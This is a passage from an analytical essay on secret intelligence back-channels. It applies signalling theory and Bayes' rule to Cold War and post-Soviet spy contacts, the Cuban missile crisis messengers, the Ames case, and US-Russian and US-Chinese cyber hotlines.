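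Crawford and Sobel found that, under some further assumptions, messages carry more information when the two sides want more similar things. According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), the sender can reveal everything if the two sides' interests coincide, but if their interests are directly opposed, the message is what game theorists call babbling, and the receiver should ignore it.

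A rival service's tip about a terrorist plot can usually be believed. Its denial of guilt is much less informative, because a guilty service and an innocent one would both want the listener to drop the subject.

### What a denial is worth

How far a denial should reduce suspicion depends on how often guilty services make one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the answer:

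P(guilty | denial) = p·a / (p·a + (1−p)·b)

The left-hand side is the probability that the service is guilty, given that it has denied responsibility. On the right, p is the probability of guilt the listener assigned before the conversation, a is the probability that a guilty service would deny responsibility, and b is the probability that an innocent one would.

If p = 0.4 and b = 1, then in 100 cases 40 services are guilty and the 60 innocent ones all deny. If a = 0.9, 36 of the guilty services also deny, so the chance that a service issuing a denial is guilty is 36 out of 96, or 0.375, barely below the listener's initial estimate of 0.4. If a = 0.3, only 12 guilty services deny, and the chance is 12 out of 72, or about 0.167.

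It is hard to see why a would ever be as low as 0.3. If innocent services always deny, a service that refuses to comment has in effect confessed, so a guilty service will stay silent only if it finds lying worse than confessing. Some services avoid this problem by never confirming or denying anything. That policy lowers both a and b, so the listener learns little from silence.

An officer's ignorance can also raise a, the chance that he denies something his country did. In 2016 the hackers came from the GRU, not from Bortnikov's FSB. If Bortnikov didn't know about the operation, he would have denied it even if he was honest. Suppose the officer on the line has only an even chance of knowing about his country's guilt, and always denies it if he doesn't know. Then a rises from 0.3 to 0.65, and his denial lowers the listener's suspicion from 0.4 to only about 0.30.

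### When honesty pays

A service might tell the truth because it wants to keep the channel. Let V be what the channel is worth to it each year, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it puts on next year's benefits relative to this year's. Losing the channel from next year onwards would cost it δV + δ²V + δ³V and so on, which adds up to δV/(1−δ). If lying brings a gain of G, and q is the chance that the other side discovers the lie and ends the channel, honesty pays when

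q·δV/(1−δ) ≥ G

With V = 1 and δ = 0.8, the channel's future is worth 4. If q = 0.5, the service does better by staying honest as long as lying would gain it no more than a limit of 2, or two years' worth of the channel. If q = 0.1, the limit falls to 0.4, and the service does better by lying whenever the gain is worth more than about five months of contact. In the formula for denials, a is the share of guilty services whose gain from lying exceeds this limit.

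The same channel can be reliable on some subjects and useless on others. The CIA had little to gain by hiding a KGB major's defection, and it told the truth in its set phrase. If it had killed him, it would have had far more to gain by lying.

The formula depends on some generous assumptions. It treats the service as a single decision-maker who will still be there to benefit from the channel later, which did not describe the KGB well in 1991. It also assumes that a lie is discovered before the next year begins or never, and that telling the truth doesn't end the channel. But if a service had killed one of the other side's officers, admitting it might end the channel faster than lying would.

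A discovered lie also probably wouldn't end the channel for good. In 1990 Milton Bearden met the KGB in East Berlin within three months of learning that Aleksandr Zhomov, his would-be defector, was a KGB plant. That deception took place outside the Gavrilov channel, but the meeting doesn't suggest that the CIA punished lies by refusing to talk. If the injured side stays away for only two years, the loss in the example falls from 4 to 1.44. Even with a 50% chance of discovery, the expected loss is then only 0.72, so a service would still benefit from a lie that gained it more than that.

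Whether a service risks a lie depends on how likely it thinks it is to be caught. Aldrich Ames could check the CIA's answers about defectors for the KGB, but the CIA didn't know this, so the risk that he would expose a lie couldn't deter it from telling one.

Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, builds a fuller theory on similar reasoning. The article models states that meet in one dispute after another, and have more at stake in some than in others. A state that the others catch bluffing has more trouble making itself believed for a while, and is less likely to get what it wants. It therefore has a reason to concede honestly when little is at stake and save its credibility for the disputes that matter most. Sartori concludes that states can communicate honestly without the pressure of a watching public. (The article has typos in its mathematics, and the author's note in MIT's *Research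 & Publications* sends readers to the appendix of a later book.)

This is hard to apply to spy services because a lie damages a reputation only if somebody discovers it. A state that threatens war over an island can be exposed as bluffing within weeks, when the other side refuses to leave. There is no comparable test of a service's claim that it didn't kill a station chief. Greek police didn't catch Welch's killers until after the KGB was gone. A reputation also depends on people remembering past conduct, and few people knew about the early Gavrilov meetings.

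### Threats that only two governments hear

Many of the messages American spy chiefs have given Russia since 2016 were threats. The traditional view is that private threats are less believable than public ones, because voters will punish a leader for backing down only if he made the threat in public.

In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) points out that the leader receiving a threat also has a public, and if the threat is made openly he may fight over something he would have conceded in private. In Kurizaki's model, a private threat of limited credibility can therefore be as compelling as a fully credible public one. The paper's example is a dispute over the border between Alaska and Canada, which ended in 1903 after President Theodore Roosevelt privately threatened Britain with force.

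Kurizaki's argument explains why someone might give in to a private threat that he half believes. It doesn't give him more reason to believe the threat, and Kurizaki accepts that secrecy conveys less information. The argument also requires the exchange to stay secret. When William Burns met Sergei Naryshkin in Ankara, the meeting became public within a day, although their exact words stayed private. The argument may apply to confessions as well as threats. A service that can admit something quietly has less to gain from lying, which lowers G.

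Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that making a threat is risky even when it does the sender no direct harm. The state that receives it may conclude that the sender is hostile and break off cooperation on unrelated matters. A state that cares little about the issue won't take that risk, so a threat is some evidence of how much the sender cares. This is true of private threats as well as public ones, but the effect is strongest between states that still have something to lose in their relationship, and by late 2022 the United States and Russia had little left. Denials carry no similar risk, so the argument gives no reason to believe them.

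Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, statistically compared Soviet statements and actions during the Berlin crisis of 1958–63 with White House assessments of Soviet resolve, using more than 18,000 declassified documents. Private statements affected those assessments more than public ones, which were noisier. Soviet actions had a larger effect than either kind of statement.

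This is good evidence that private messages get attention. But it comes from a single crisis, and it measures whether the White House changed its mind without assessing whether any change was justified.

### Secret messages that do cost something

A private message can be credible if the other side could harm the sender by publishing it. *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) argues that this is how leaders reassure enemies in secret. A leader with strong opposition at home sends a friendly assurance to an adversary, who could then ruin him by revealing it. The adversary infers that he wouldn't have taken the risk unless he meant it. Yarhi-Milo tests the argument on Nixon's secret assurances to the Chinese leadership in 1972 and on the talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization that led to the Oslo accord of 1993.

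One objection is that the threat of exposure may be empty. China also wanted better relations with the United States, and publishing Nixon's words would have endangered them. A determined liar might also accept the risk if the deception were valuable enough. And the argument applies much better to concessions than to denials. An American president would have been in trouble if Beijing had published his promises about Taiwan, but revealing that the KGB had privately denied a murder would not have embarrassed it.

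Actions can also carry a message in secret. *Covert Communication* (Carson and Yarhi-Milo, 2017) examines Soviet and American covert interventions in Angola and Afghanistan. When one superpower secretly sent weapons, the other usually noticed and drew conclusions about how determined the sender was. Unlike an empty promise, sending weapons cost money that the sender couldn't recover, might provoke the other side into sending more, and could cause a scandal at home if exposed.

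Lindsey O'Rourke, a political scientist who studies covert regime change, finds the argument persuasive overall but raises some questions about it in *Article Review 76* (2017). Covert action is cheaper than open intervention and less likely to escalate, so an adversary could just as well take it as a sign of weakness. Carson and Yarhi-Milo had already answered that this depends on the alternatives. If open intervention is out of the question, the adversary will compare covert action with doing nothing. But O'Rourke counts 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War against 6 open ones, and says that in most of the covert cases Washington could have invaded but didn't care enough to do so. States also have many other reasons for secrecy, so it isn't obvious how an adversary would know that a secret shipment of rifles is meant as a message.

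To prove its innocence, a service must do something that is easy for an innocent service but hard for a guilty one. Opening its files would meet this test if innocent services didn't also keep secrets in them. Vadim Bakatin made a convincing sacrifice when he handed over the plans for the listening devices in the American embassy, but it proved the KGB's guilt.

Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, suggest a different test. A government that acts friendly while planning something hostile has to keep the plan from leaking, so it limits who can discuss it and watches those who do. These precautions make the plan less effective. If a government finds it hard to keep its planning secret, the absence of any sign of hostility is evidence of good intentions. The test works poorly for intelligence services, because they routinely conceal their work and already take most of these precautions.

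A guilty government can also prepare an innocent explanation. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2026) describes how observers can suspect secret action without direct evidence, simply because a government got what it wanted. A cover story is a public action that offers another explanation for the result. Zhomov's false explanation of how the CIA had lost its agents served a similar purpose, but he gave it in secret. An alternative explanation is therefore most useful if the listener can check it without relying on the accused service, as the KGB might have done by asking Brazilian officials about Leonid Nikitenko's heart attack.

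### Bolshakov and the missiles

Georgi Bolshakov was a GRU officer who first came to Washington posing as a journalist and returned in 1959 as a press attaché. As Usdin recounts, a newspaper reporter introduced him to Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, in May 1961. The two men met more than 40 times over the next 15 months. Kennedy took no notes, kept most of the meetings off his official calendar, and dismissed the FBI's warnings that he was dealing with a professional intelligence officer.

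In August 1962 President Kennedy, hoping to lower tensions, told Bolshakov that he had ordered the military to stop its aerial inspections of Soviet ships bound for Cuba. Bolshakov flew to Russia the next day to tell the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. He and others brought back assurances that the Soviet weapons going to Cuba were defensive. That October the Americans found nuclear missiles there. Robert Kennedy later wrote, "We had been deceived by Khrushchev, but we had also fooled ourselves."

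The honesty formula fits this case well, but the result is not reassuring. Moscow could not have expected the lie to last, because the missiles could frighten nobody while they stayed secret. So q was close to 1, and in the example above, honesty could have outweighed a gain worth four years of the channel. Khrushchev evidently valued the missiles more than that, and losing Bolshakov was a small part of what he gave up for them. *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002), an article in the CIA's own journal, describes deception about the deployment as the foundation of the whole venture.

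More than a year of friendly meetings had also made the lie more useful. A lie from a stranger would have gained the Soviets little, but the Kennedys considered Bolshakov a friend. In Bayes' rule, this meant they underestimated a, the probability that he would issue a denial even if their suspicion was true, which was close to 1. Someone who starts with a suspicion of 0.4 and wrongly assumes that a is 0.3 will lower it to 0.167 after the denial, when it should have stayed close to 0.4.

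Usdin presents Bolshakov as following a script from Moscow. Bolshakov may not have known what the ships were carrying, since a government planning a surprise has good reason to keep its messengers ignorant. If so, Robert Kennedy could have been right about Bolshakov's character and still been wrong to believe him.

The channel did not survive. In a cable on 5 November, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin (1962), reported that Robert Kennedy had promised Bolshakov a meeting with the president, never arranged it, and stopped seeing him. According to an editor's note to the cable, this was because the Kennedys had concluded that Moscow used Bolshakov to mislead them. This supports Sartori's claim that liars lose some of their ability to communicate. But most of the penalty fell on Bolshakov. Dobrynin had also passed on false assurances that September, yet Robert Kennedy was negotiating with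 Dobrynin again by the end of October because the two governments badly needed to talk.

### Scali and Feklisov

The other secret contact of the crisis had a bigger problem than dishonesty. Alexander Feklisov, the KGB's station chief in Washington, occasionally had lunch with John Scali, a reporter for ABC News, who told the FBI about their meetings. On Friday 26 October 1962, when an American attack on Cuba looked likely, the two men met at the Occidental Restaurant near the White House.

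Scali believed he had received a Soviet offer. The Soviets would dismantle the missile bases under United Nations supervision, Fidel Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States would pledge not to invade Cuba. Scali described Feklisov as haggard and afraid of war. He took the offer to the State Department, where Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought it was the first concrete proposal from the Soviet leadership. The White House considered it together with a vaguer private letter from Khrushchev that arrived the same afternoon.

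Fursenko and Naftali (1995), in *Using KGB Documents*, found Feklisov's own report of the lunch in the KGB's files. It nearly reverses the two men's roles, with Scali as the frightened one. Scali asked whether the Soviets would occupy West Berlin if the Americans attacked Cuba, and Feklisov said they would do at least that. Scali then wondered aloud why Castro couldn't offer to remove the missiles in exchange for a guarantee against invasion. Feklisov replied that the Cubans had already suggested something similar at the United Nations. He did not treat Scali's idea as an American offer, and he waited until the evening to tell Moscow.

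That evening Scali asked for another meeting, at the Statler Hotel. He said that the highest authority had cleared him to tell Feklisov that the proposal had "real possibilities". Rusk thought he was answering a Soviet offer, but Feklisov took it for a new American one and repeatedly asked whether Scali really spoke for the White House.

His cable reached Moscow at 2:20 the next afternoon (early morning in Washington). The KGB took an hour to decipher and summarise it, and it then sat in the chairman's office for another four hours. By the time the foreign ministry received a copy, Khrushchev had already sent Kennedy a second letter with a new demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. The White House sent Scali to complain to Feklisov about the change. Feklisov's report of that complaint reached the foreign ministry an hour after Khrushchev had publicly agreed to withdraw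 the Soviet missiles from Cuba.

Either man may have misreported the lunch. In his memoirs, published in 1994, Feklisov denied that he and Scali discussed a settlement there, but his own cable contradicts this. A diplomat who worked at the Soviet embassy later said that neither he nor Dobrynin could tell whether Feklisov or Scali had made the proposal. The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017) says that it has never been clear whether Feklisov was acting on instructions. Any instructions are unlikely to have come from the Kremlin, because the files show that Feklisov had to explain to his own headquarters who Scali was, and that nobody there gave the cable priority.

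Bolshakov did carry messages for Khrushchev, and some of them were false. Feklisov may have believed what he said over lunch, but he had no authority to make an offer. A service that receives a message therefore has to judge both whether the other government is telling the truth and whether the messenger speaks for it. A recognised channel mostly settles the second question. Krassilnikov and Bearden never had to ask each other whether their headquarters knew that they were meeting. But an officer whose meeting has been approved may still give false answers, and he may not know what other parts of his government are doing.

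In the end President Kennedy sent his brother, whose authority nobody could doubt. On the night of 27 October, Robert Kennedy gave Dobrynin a private assurance that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey if the arrangement stayed secret. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, an open agreement would have looked to the public and to NATO allies like a concession to blackmail. Secrecy here let the side making the threats give something up, whereas in Kurizaki's argument it lets the threatened side do so.

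Khrushchev wanted the promise in writing. Robert Kennedy handed Khrushchev's letter back, as Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*. According to a Soviet record of such a conversation, now in the National Security Archive, Kennedy said that such a document appearing could do "irreparable harm to my political career". He added that the Soviet missiles had brought "uncertainty and suspicion even into confidential channels". He reminded Dobrynin that an earlier promise from the president, about American soldiers in Thailand, had also been oral.

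He was appealing to a reputation for honesty, as in Sartori's theory, and admitting the kind of vulnerability that Yarhi-Milo thinks makes a secret promise credible. But he refused to sign anything, which made it harder for the Soviets to use that vulnerability against him. Khrushchev had a better safeguard, because he could find out within months whether the missiles were still in Turkey. The Americans had removed them by the end of April 1963.

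## What the contacts cost and how they are exploited

Contact with a rival can harm a service even if neither side lies, because a question reveals what the asker already knows. Robert Gates could ask the KGB about General Polyakov because the Soviets had already caught Polyakov. Asking about an agent who had stopped turning up might have got him killed.

In August 1985 a Soviet official who was spying for the CIA in a European country went home on leave and didn't return to his post. The CIA learned in December that the Soviets had arrested him, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). It could hardly have asked the KGB about him in the meantime, because asking would have revealed that he was a CIA agent. The Soviets uncovered more than 20 American operations in this period, and the CIA could not ask the KGB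 why, even though that was the most urgent question it had about the KGB.

Answers can also help a rival in ways the service giving them doesn't suspect. The KGB had to consider whether Aldrich Ames, its spy inside the CIA, was genuine, because the Americans might have found him out and started feeding him false information. One test was to compare his reports with facts it had from elsewhere. In 1990 Ames warned the KGB that one of its officers was passing documents to the CIA. The officer, Aleksandr Zhomov, was doing so on KGB orders. As Orleans points out, the KGB could therefore compare Ames's account with its own records and judge how much he knew and whether he was still willing to share it.

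The CIA's replies about defectors gave the KGB a similar way to check Ames's reports. Suppose Ames reported that a missing major was living in Virginia, and the CIA then told the KGB that the major was well and in another country, which would match Ames's account. The Los Angeles Times suggests that such replies may have helped the KGB confirm that Ames was telling the truth.

But it was a weak check. The CIA's set phrase showed only that the man was alive, free and abroad. If the CIA had been controlling Ames, the senior officers who answered the KGB's questions would probably have known and could have made the two stories agree. The KGB also had much better evidence by then, because the Soviets had arrested and executed agents whom Ames had named. By May 1989 the KGB had paid him more than $1.8 million, so it can't have had many doubts left.

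### Lunch with permission

Both services feared that a mole might use a Gavrilov meeting to see his handler (the officer who directs him and collects his information). Nobody has shown that this ever happened, but Ames used meetings of another kind to see his handler for years.

In 1984 Ames began helping a CIA office in Washington that was looking for Soviet officials to recruit. One of them was Sergey Chuvakhin, an arms control specialist at the Soviet embassy. Both the CIA and the FBI approved Ames's contact with him. On 16 April 1985 Ames went to the embassy, asked for Chuvakhin, and gave the duty officer an envelope meant for the senior KGB officer there. It contained some secrets and a request for $50,000. A month later the KGB agreed to pay and proposed Chuvakhin as the go-between.

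On 13 June Ames gave Chuvakhin five to seven pounds of documents, which identified more than ten of the CIA's and FBI's best sources. The FBI later counted over 14 meetings between the two men from May 1985 to July 1986. Ames had permission to meet Chuvakhin, so their lunches would have looked legitimate to anyone watching. Ames usually left with $20,000 to $50,000 in cash.

Ames was supposed to report every meeting, but by July 1985 he had stopped filing reports. The FBI asked the CIA about the missing reports two or three times, but neither agency pursued the matter. Senior managers in the Soviet Division later told investigators that they hadn't known about the lunches and would have forbidden them, because Ames's job gave him access to the CIA's operations against Soviet intelligence officers. He then went to Rome and did the same thing with another Soviet diplomat.

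Espionage became more awkward for him after he returned to Washington in 1989, because he no longer had an approved Soviet contact there. He used dead drops, hidden places where one person leaves a package for another to collect. In Rome he had routinely handed over inches of paper at a time, but the drops were too small for that. He also had less access to secrets by 1992, when he complained to his handlers, "It was easier to simply hand over cables!"

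By then the Gavrilov meetings had given way to open cooperation between the CIA and the Russian services, including on drugs. Ames had moved to the CIA's Counternarcotics Center, and his new job took him to Moscow on official business. In a September 1993 message, he told his handlers that they had probably heard about him from "your (and now my) colleagues". He was due to attend a conference in Moscow in February 1994. The FBI had not yet caught him meeting a Russian, but it feared that postponing his travel again would alert him, so it arrested him before the trip. A CIA team then went to Moscow to talk to the Russian services but got nothing from them.

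### Bearden loses interest in the KGB

Milton Bearden's meetings with the KGB changed his opinion of it. He watched its officers grow more frustrated as their colleagues defected, and he concluded long before other senior CIA officials that the KGB had lost and no longer threatened the United States. According to the Los Angeles Times, he then told CIA stations abroad that the Soviet Division had little interest in recruiting more KGB officers. Each defector cost at least $1 million, and Bearden thought the agency had enough of them. In Africa and elsewhere, CIA officers whose main job had been to recruit Soviets from the local embassy found it hard to justify their jobs.

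*A Defection Case that Marked the Times* (Tellaray, 2012), a CIA officer's memoir, describes this mood from the field. A KGB officer approached Tellaray outside his house and demanded to be on the next plane to the United States with his family. Some people at headquarters then believed that a KGB officer was worth no more to the CIA than a foreign taxi driver. Headquarters took more interest once Tellaray began sending in the man's information. The defector eventually handed over top-secret documents, and his debriefing produced hundreds of reports and led to the closure of several KGB networks.

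Other defectors revealed that the Soviet Union was still developing biological weapons in violation of international agreements. Michael Sulick, who wrote the introduction to Tellaray's article, says information from defectors persuaded headquarters to relax its restrictions.

Bearden's defence was that his critics hadn't seen what he saw through the channel. It has some merit, because the KGB really was falling apart. But the KGB's best source, Ames, was still working for it when Bearden met its counterintelligence chiefs in Karlshorst, and he went on working for the SVR afterwards. The meetings gave Bearden a good view of the KGB's morale but didn't reveal Ames. Because the meetings were secret, many colleagues who disagreed with Bearden also couldn't examine his evidence.

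The Moscow Times reported that critics also connect Bearden's policy with the CIA's loss of Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who had spent 12 years secretly taking notes on the agency's foreign intelligence files. In 1992 he carried samples of his notes to the American embassies in Riga and Vilnius. The CIA turned him away several times, according to The Guardian's *KGB defector turned to Britain only after US rejected him several times* (2025). A young diplomat at the British embassy in Vilnius asked him to come back, and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, then got Mitrokhin, his family and his archive out.

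In *The Spy in the Archive*, Ericson (2025), a CIA officer writing under a pen name, calls the CIA's decision "almost inexplicable", given that the agency was hunting for the mole who turned out to be Ames. But Mitrokhin couldn't have identified Ames, because he had retired from the KGB in 1984, the year before Ames volunteered. At best, his notes might have helped the investigators discard false leads about earlier traitors, one of which had occupied them for more than a year.

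It is also doubtful that Bearden was to blame. Mitrokhin had dressed as a dishevelled villager to get past border guards, and The Guardian reports that embassy staff did not take him seriously because of the disguise. Headquarters was also at fault, since some of the refusals followed its instructions and it once failed to act on a cable about him. Its conduct would fit a lingering belief that KGB men were no longer worth the money, but the CIA had already relaxed its restrictions by 1992, and neither Ericson nor The Guardian mentions Bearden. The United States eventually got full access to Mitrokhin's material in return for paying to resettle him.

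### The spy chiefs come to Washington

In January 2018 the heads of the SVR and the FSB, Sergei Naryshkin and Alexander Bortnikov, visited Washington. Igor Korobov, the head of the GRU, also came, according to *Why the Directors of Russia's Intelligence Agencies Visited Washington* (Frolov, 2018). Naryshkin had been under American sanctions since 2014 and could not enter the country without the secretary of state's permission (The Moscow Times, *Russia's Spy Chief Visited Washington Amid Publication of Kremlin List*). He met Director of National Intelligence Dan Coats and CIA Director Mike Pompeo.

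The visit stayed secret for about a week, until the Russian state news agency and the Russian ambassador announced it on 30 January. The timing was awkward for the Trump administration, which had just decided against new sanctions over Russia's interference in the 2016 election. A Dutch newspaper had also recently reported that the SVR ran a hacking group suspected of stealing Democratic Party emails.

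Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called the timing suspicious, according to PBS's *Democrats question U.S. meeting with Russian spy chiefs*. He asked whether Naryshkin's visit was the reason the administration had decided to "forgo sanctions", according to WHYY's *Russian spy chief reportedly met with U.S. intelligence officials despite sanctions*. He also asked how Naryshkin had entered the country.

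Pompeo replied in a letter that American officials met their Russian counterparts periodically, as their predecessors had, to keep Americans safe. He said they discussed subjects on which the two countries disagreed and "pull no punches". Schumer's spokesman called the letter "responsive to approximately none of the questions" (Landay, 2018, *CIA Director Pompeo defends meetings with Russian spy chiefs*).

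Only the timing connects the visit to the decision on sanctions. The complaint that the visit gave Russia standing is stronger. An American intelligence official told Landay that Russia, after years of keeping such meetings quiet, had publicised these to cause discord in Washington and show that it was not isolated. The official was anonymous and had reason to shift the blame to Moscow, but Russia did announce the visit, and an argument in Washington followed.

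Pompeo's best argument for the meeting was the CIA's recent warning about a planned attack in St Petersburg, which he said could have killed Americans. But the CIA had delivered that warning in December without inviting Naryshkin to its headquarters. Frolov thought secret meetings were the best hope for restoring relations, though the Russians undermined them by making this one public.

### Names on a list

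A government can use counterterrorism contacts to pursue its opponents abroad. In March 2004, a few months after Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, the CIA flew Abdel Hakim Belhaj and his pregnant wife, Fatima Boudchar, from Bangkok to Tripoli, where the Libyans imprisoned them. Belhaj was the exiled leader of an armed Islamist group that wanted to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. In 2011 Human Rights Watch found a letter in Tripoli in which a senior MI6 officer congratulated Libya's intelligence chief on Belhaj's arrival. The British government apologised to the couple in 2018.

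Belhaj had led an armed group, so American and British officials could regard handing him over as counterterrorism. The handover also gave Gaddafi custody of an enemy and the enemy's wife.

The Russians asked for similar help when they gave Douglas London's analysts a list of "terrorists" that turned out to contain exiled dissidents. There is no sign that the CIA gave it. But even a refusal can be useful to the service that sent the list if it reveals that the Americans know where someone on it lives.

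Ignoring all such lists would be dangerous. The FSB's memorandum about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who later bombed the Boston Marathon, also gave a name and an accusation of extremism with little evidence. The receiving service has to investigate for itself and withhold its findings from the sender until it knows why the sender is asking.

### Who else finds out

In 2018 the American public learned about the Russian visit from the Russians. Legislators can't question a meeting they haven't heard of, and Schumer's experience suggests they may get few answers afterwards. Diplomats also worry that the other side will use the spies to reopen issues the diplomats thought were settled. Telling the foreign ministers about each meeting, as Gates wanted in 1990, makes that harder.

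Allies worry that the conversation may be about them. Ukraine had advance notice of William Burns's meeting with Naryshkin in 2022 and of John Ratcliffe's trip in 2026, but the notice didn't let it check what the Americans said. The Russians can exploit this by publishing their own version of a conversation, as Naryshkin did after Burns's call about the Wagner mutiny.

European governments had similar concerns about the wider talks between Washington and Moscow. In August 2025 CBS News reported that Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, had ordered agencies not to share information about the Ukraine peace negotiations even with America's closest allies. That November an American peace plan leaked. An envoy of President Trump had worked on it with a Kremlin envoy. Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, responded that no plan could work without Ukrainian and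 European support.

Such distrust could eventually lead allies to give the CIA less information. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they had become more careful about what they shared with the Americans. They cited human rights and the politicisation of intelligence, not the CIA's contacts with Russia. It would be hard to show that those contacts alone have made any ally share less.

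### What the safeguards prevent

The rule that officers go in pairs would have ruined Ames's lunches, though he could still have used dead drops.

Investigators can use written records to check an officer's account against other evidence, even years later. Ames had reported some of his early meetings with Chuvakhin, and the FBI's Washington field office had records of many more. In 1992 investigators matched the dates of the meetings with large deposits in his bank accounts, which finally made him the main suspect. They might have caught him much sooner if anyone had insisted in 1985 that he file the missing reports. Records are also useful if the other side publishes a misleading account of a conversation, but a mole in the office could steal them.

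An agreed agenda lets a service decide beforehand which questions it can safely ask. It also helps keep officers away from subjects that belong to diplomats, although Gates and Kryuchkov discussed such subjects anyway.

Political approval stops officers from making policy on their own and makes someone accountable for the meeting. It can't stop the other side from announcing the visit. Approval of any kind also gives little protection if whoever gives it doesn't consider what the officer could betray. Ames, for example, had permission from his immediate supervisor, the local CIA office and the FBI.

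None of these precautions would have done much to prevent Bearden's change of mind. The CIA's chief of counterintelligence was with him at Karlshorst, and nobody has accused Bearden of giving anything away. It might have helped to tell a few colleagues who disagreed with him what the KGB was saying, so they could argue with him about what it meant.

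## Contact lines for hacking disputes

Spy services keep most of their contacts secret, but governments have announced the lines they built for disputes over computer break-ins. Official texts set out who answers at each end and what the two sides can send. It is harder to find out how well the lines work, because most of the public evidence comes from a handful of incidents. Research on how states put such measures into practice also remains limited, according to the European think tank interface.

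### Washington and Moscow, 2013–2016

In June 2013, Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on three communication links for hacking incidents, which the White House described in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*. One connected the two countries' computer emergency response teams (CERTs), which help organisations find and recover from break-ins. The teams would exchange technical signs of malware that seemed to come from each other's territory.

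The two governments would use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, linked since 1987, for formal inquiries about serious incidents. Staff at the State Department in Washington and the Defence Ministry in Moscow were on duty around the clock and would forward each question to the authority that should know the answer. In a crisis, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council could speak over a secure voice line.

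The presidents also created a working group, which first met in Washington that November, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*. It had little time to achieve anything, because the United States suspended its parent commission the following spring, after Russia seized Crimea. The links stayed in place, but the officials who might have to use them no longer met regularly.

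John Brennan's call to the FSB had not stopped the hacking, so on 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election, the Obama administration complained through the nuclear centres. The White House later confirmed that the message concerned "malicious cyberactivity" aimed at state election systems, according to a news report quoted by Election Law Blog. *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016) concludes that the message probably went by e-mail, although newspapers called the link a red phone. The columnist David Ignatius, quoted by VOA, wrote that the message used a template designed for crises.

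Part of the message read, "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace," according to The Independent. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that Russia confirmed receipt the next day but answered only after the election, when it denied the accusation. A senior intelligence official told NBC that the American message was "muddled" and gave no clear warning about consequences, according to emptywheel, a national security blog. The blog objected to the leak of this criticism, since such a link depends on both sides being able to speak frankly.

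The message reached Moscow within a day. But the 2013 agreement was designed to clear up misunderstandings, and Russia had acted deliberately. The Russian end of the link was also in the Defence Ministry, which includes the GRU, whose officers had hacked the Democrats. The Americans were therefore complaining to the ministry responsible, although the staff on duty there presumably knew nothing about the operation and could not have stopped it.

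### Ransomware and the FSB's arrests

Five years later the United States made a request that was easier to grant. In May 2021 criminals whom American officials believed to be in Russia attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The company shut down its fuel pipeline, which left petrol stations in the south-eastern United States without fuel. A few weeks later another group, REvil, attacked the meat company JBS.

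President Biden raised the problem with Putin in Geneva that June and handed over a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that he considered off limits. The two governments then set up regular talks between experts. Anne Neuberger of the White House's National Security Council led the American side, and Russia's Security Council led the Russian side. American officials passed on information about particular criminals and asked Russia to act against them.

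The two sides disagreed about whether anyone was using the proper line. After Biden telephoned Putin on 9 July about another REvil attack, the Kremlin said that American agencies had sent no requests in the past month. American officials said they had sent several. If complaints can go through more than one channel, a government that doesn't want to act can say that a complaint should have come through a different one.

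On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced that it had raided 25 addresses linked to 14 suspected members of REvil at the request of the United States, and had seized more than 426 million roubles and 20 expensive cars. An American official welcomed the arrests and said that one of the men was also responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline.

This is the clearest case of a complaint about hacking that led to action by the other government. Russia gave up fairly little, though, because the FSB arrested members of a group that had already lost most of its usefulness. REvil had gone offline the previous October, after the United States and its partners broke into its servers. Russia also had tens of thousands of troops near Ukraine and was negotiating with Washington about them the same week as the arrests, which may have been a hint of what cooperation could bring, or of what the Americans would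 lose if they imposed sanctions.

In April, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, told the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta that the United States had withdrawn from the talks and closed the channel. The prosecution continued without much American evidence, and the charges mainly concerned stolen bank card data. A Russian court sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years in October 2024. Another four received five-year sentences in June 2025, but the court released them because of time already spent in custody.

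### The promise of September 2015

The United States and China tried to agree on what hackers should not do, then set up a contact line for complaints. In the summer of 2015, American officials were preparing sanctions over the theft of trade secrets. President Xi Jinping sent Meng Jianzhu to Washington for several days of talks shortly before his own state visit that September. Meng supervised China's police and its civilian intelligence service, the MSS, for the Communist Party, so he had authority over many of the people the Americans were complaining about.

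On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. The pledge left both governments free to hack each other for ordinary espionage, which the United States had no intention of giving up.

According to the White House's fact sheet on the visit, each country would respond promptly when the other asked for information or help over malicious activity coming from its territory. Ministers would meet twice a year to review the responses, and a hotline would handle problems with requests. The attorney general and secretary of homeland security led the American side, and a minister led the Chinese side. Police and justice officials took part, as did the MSS and representatives of the American intelligence agencies. The dialogue therefore brought the two countries'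 intelligence services together under the supervision of ministers responsible mainly for law enforcement.

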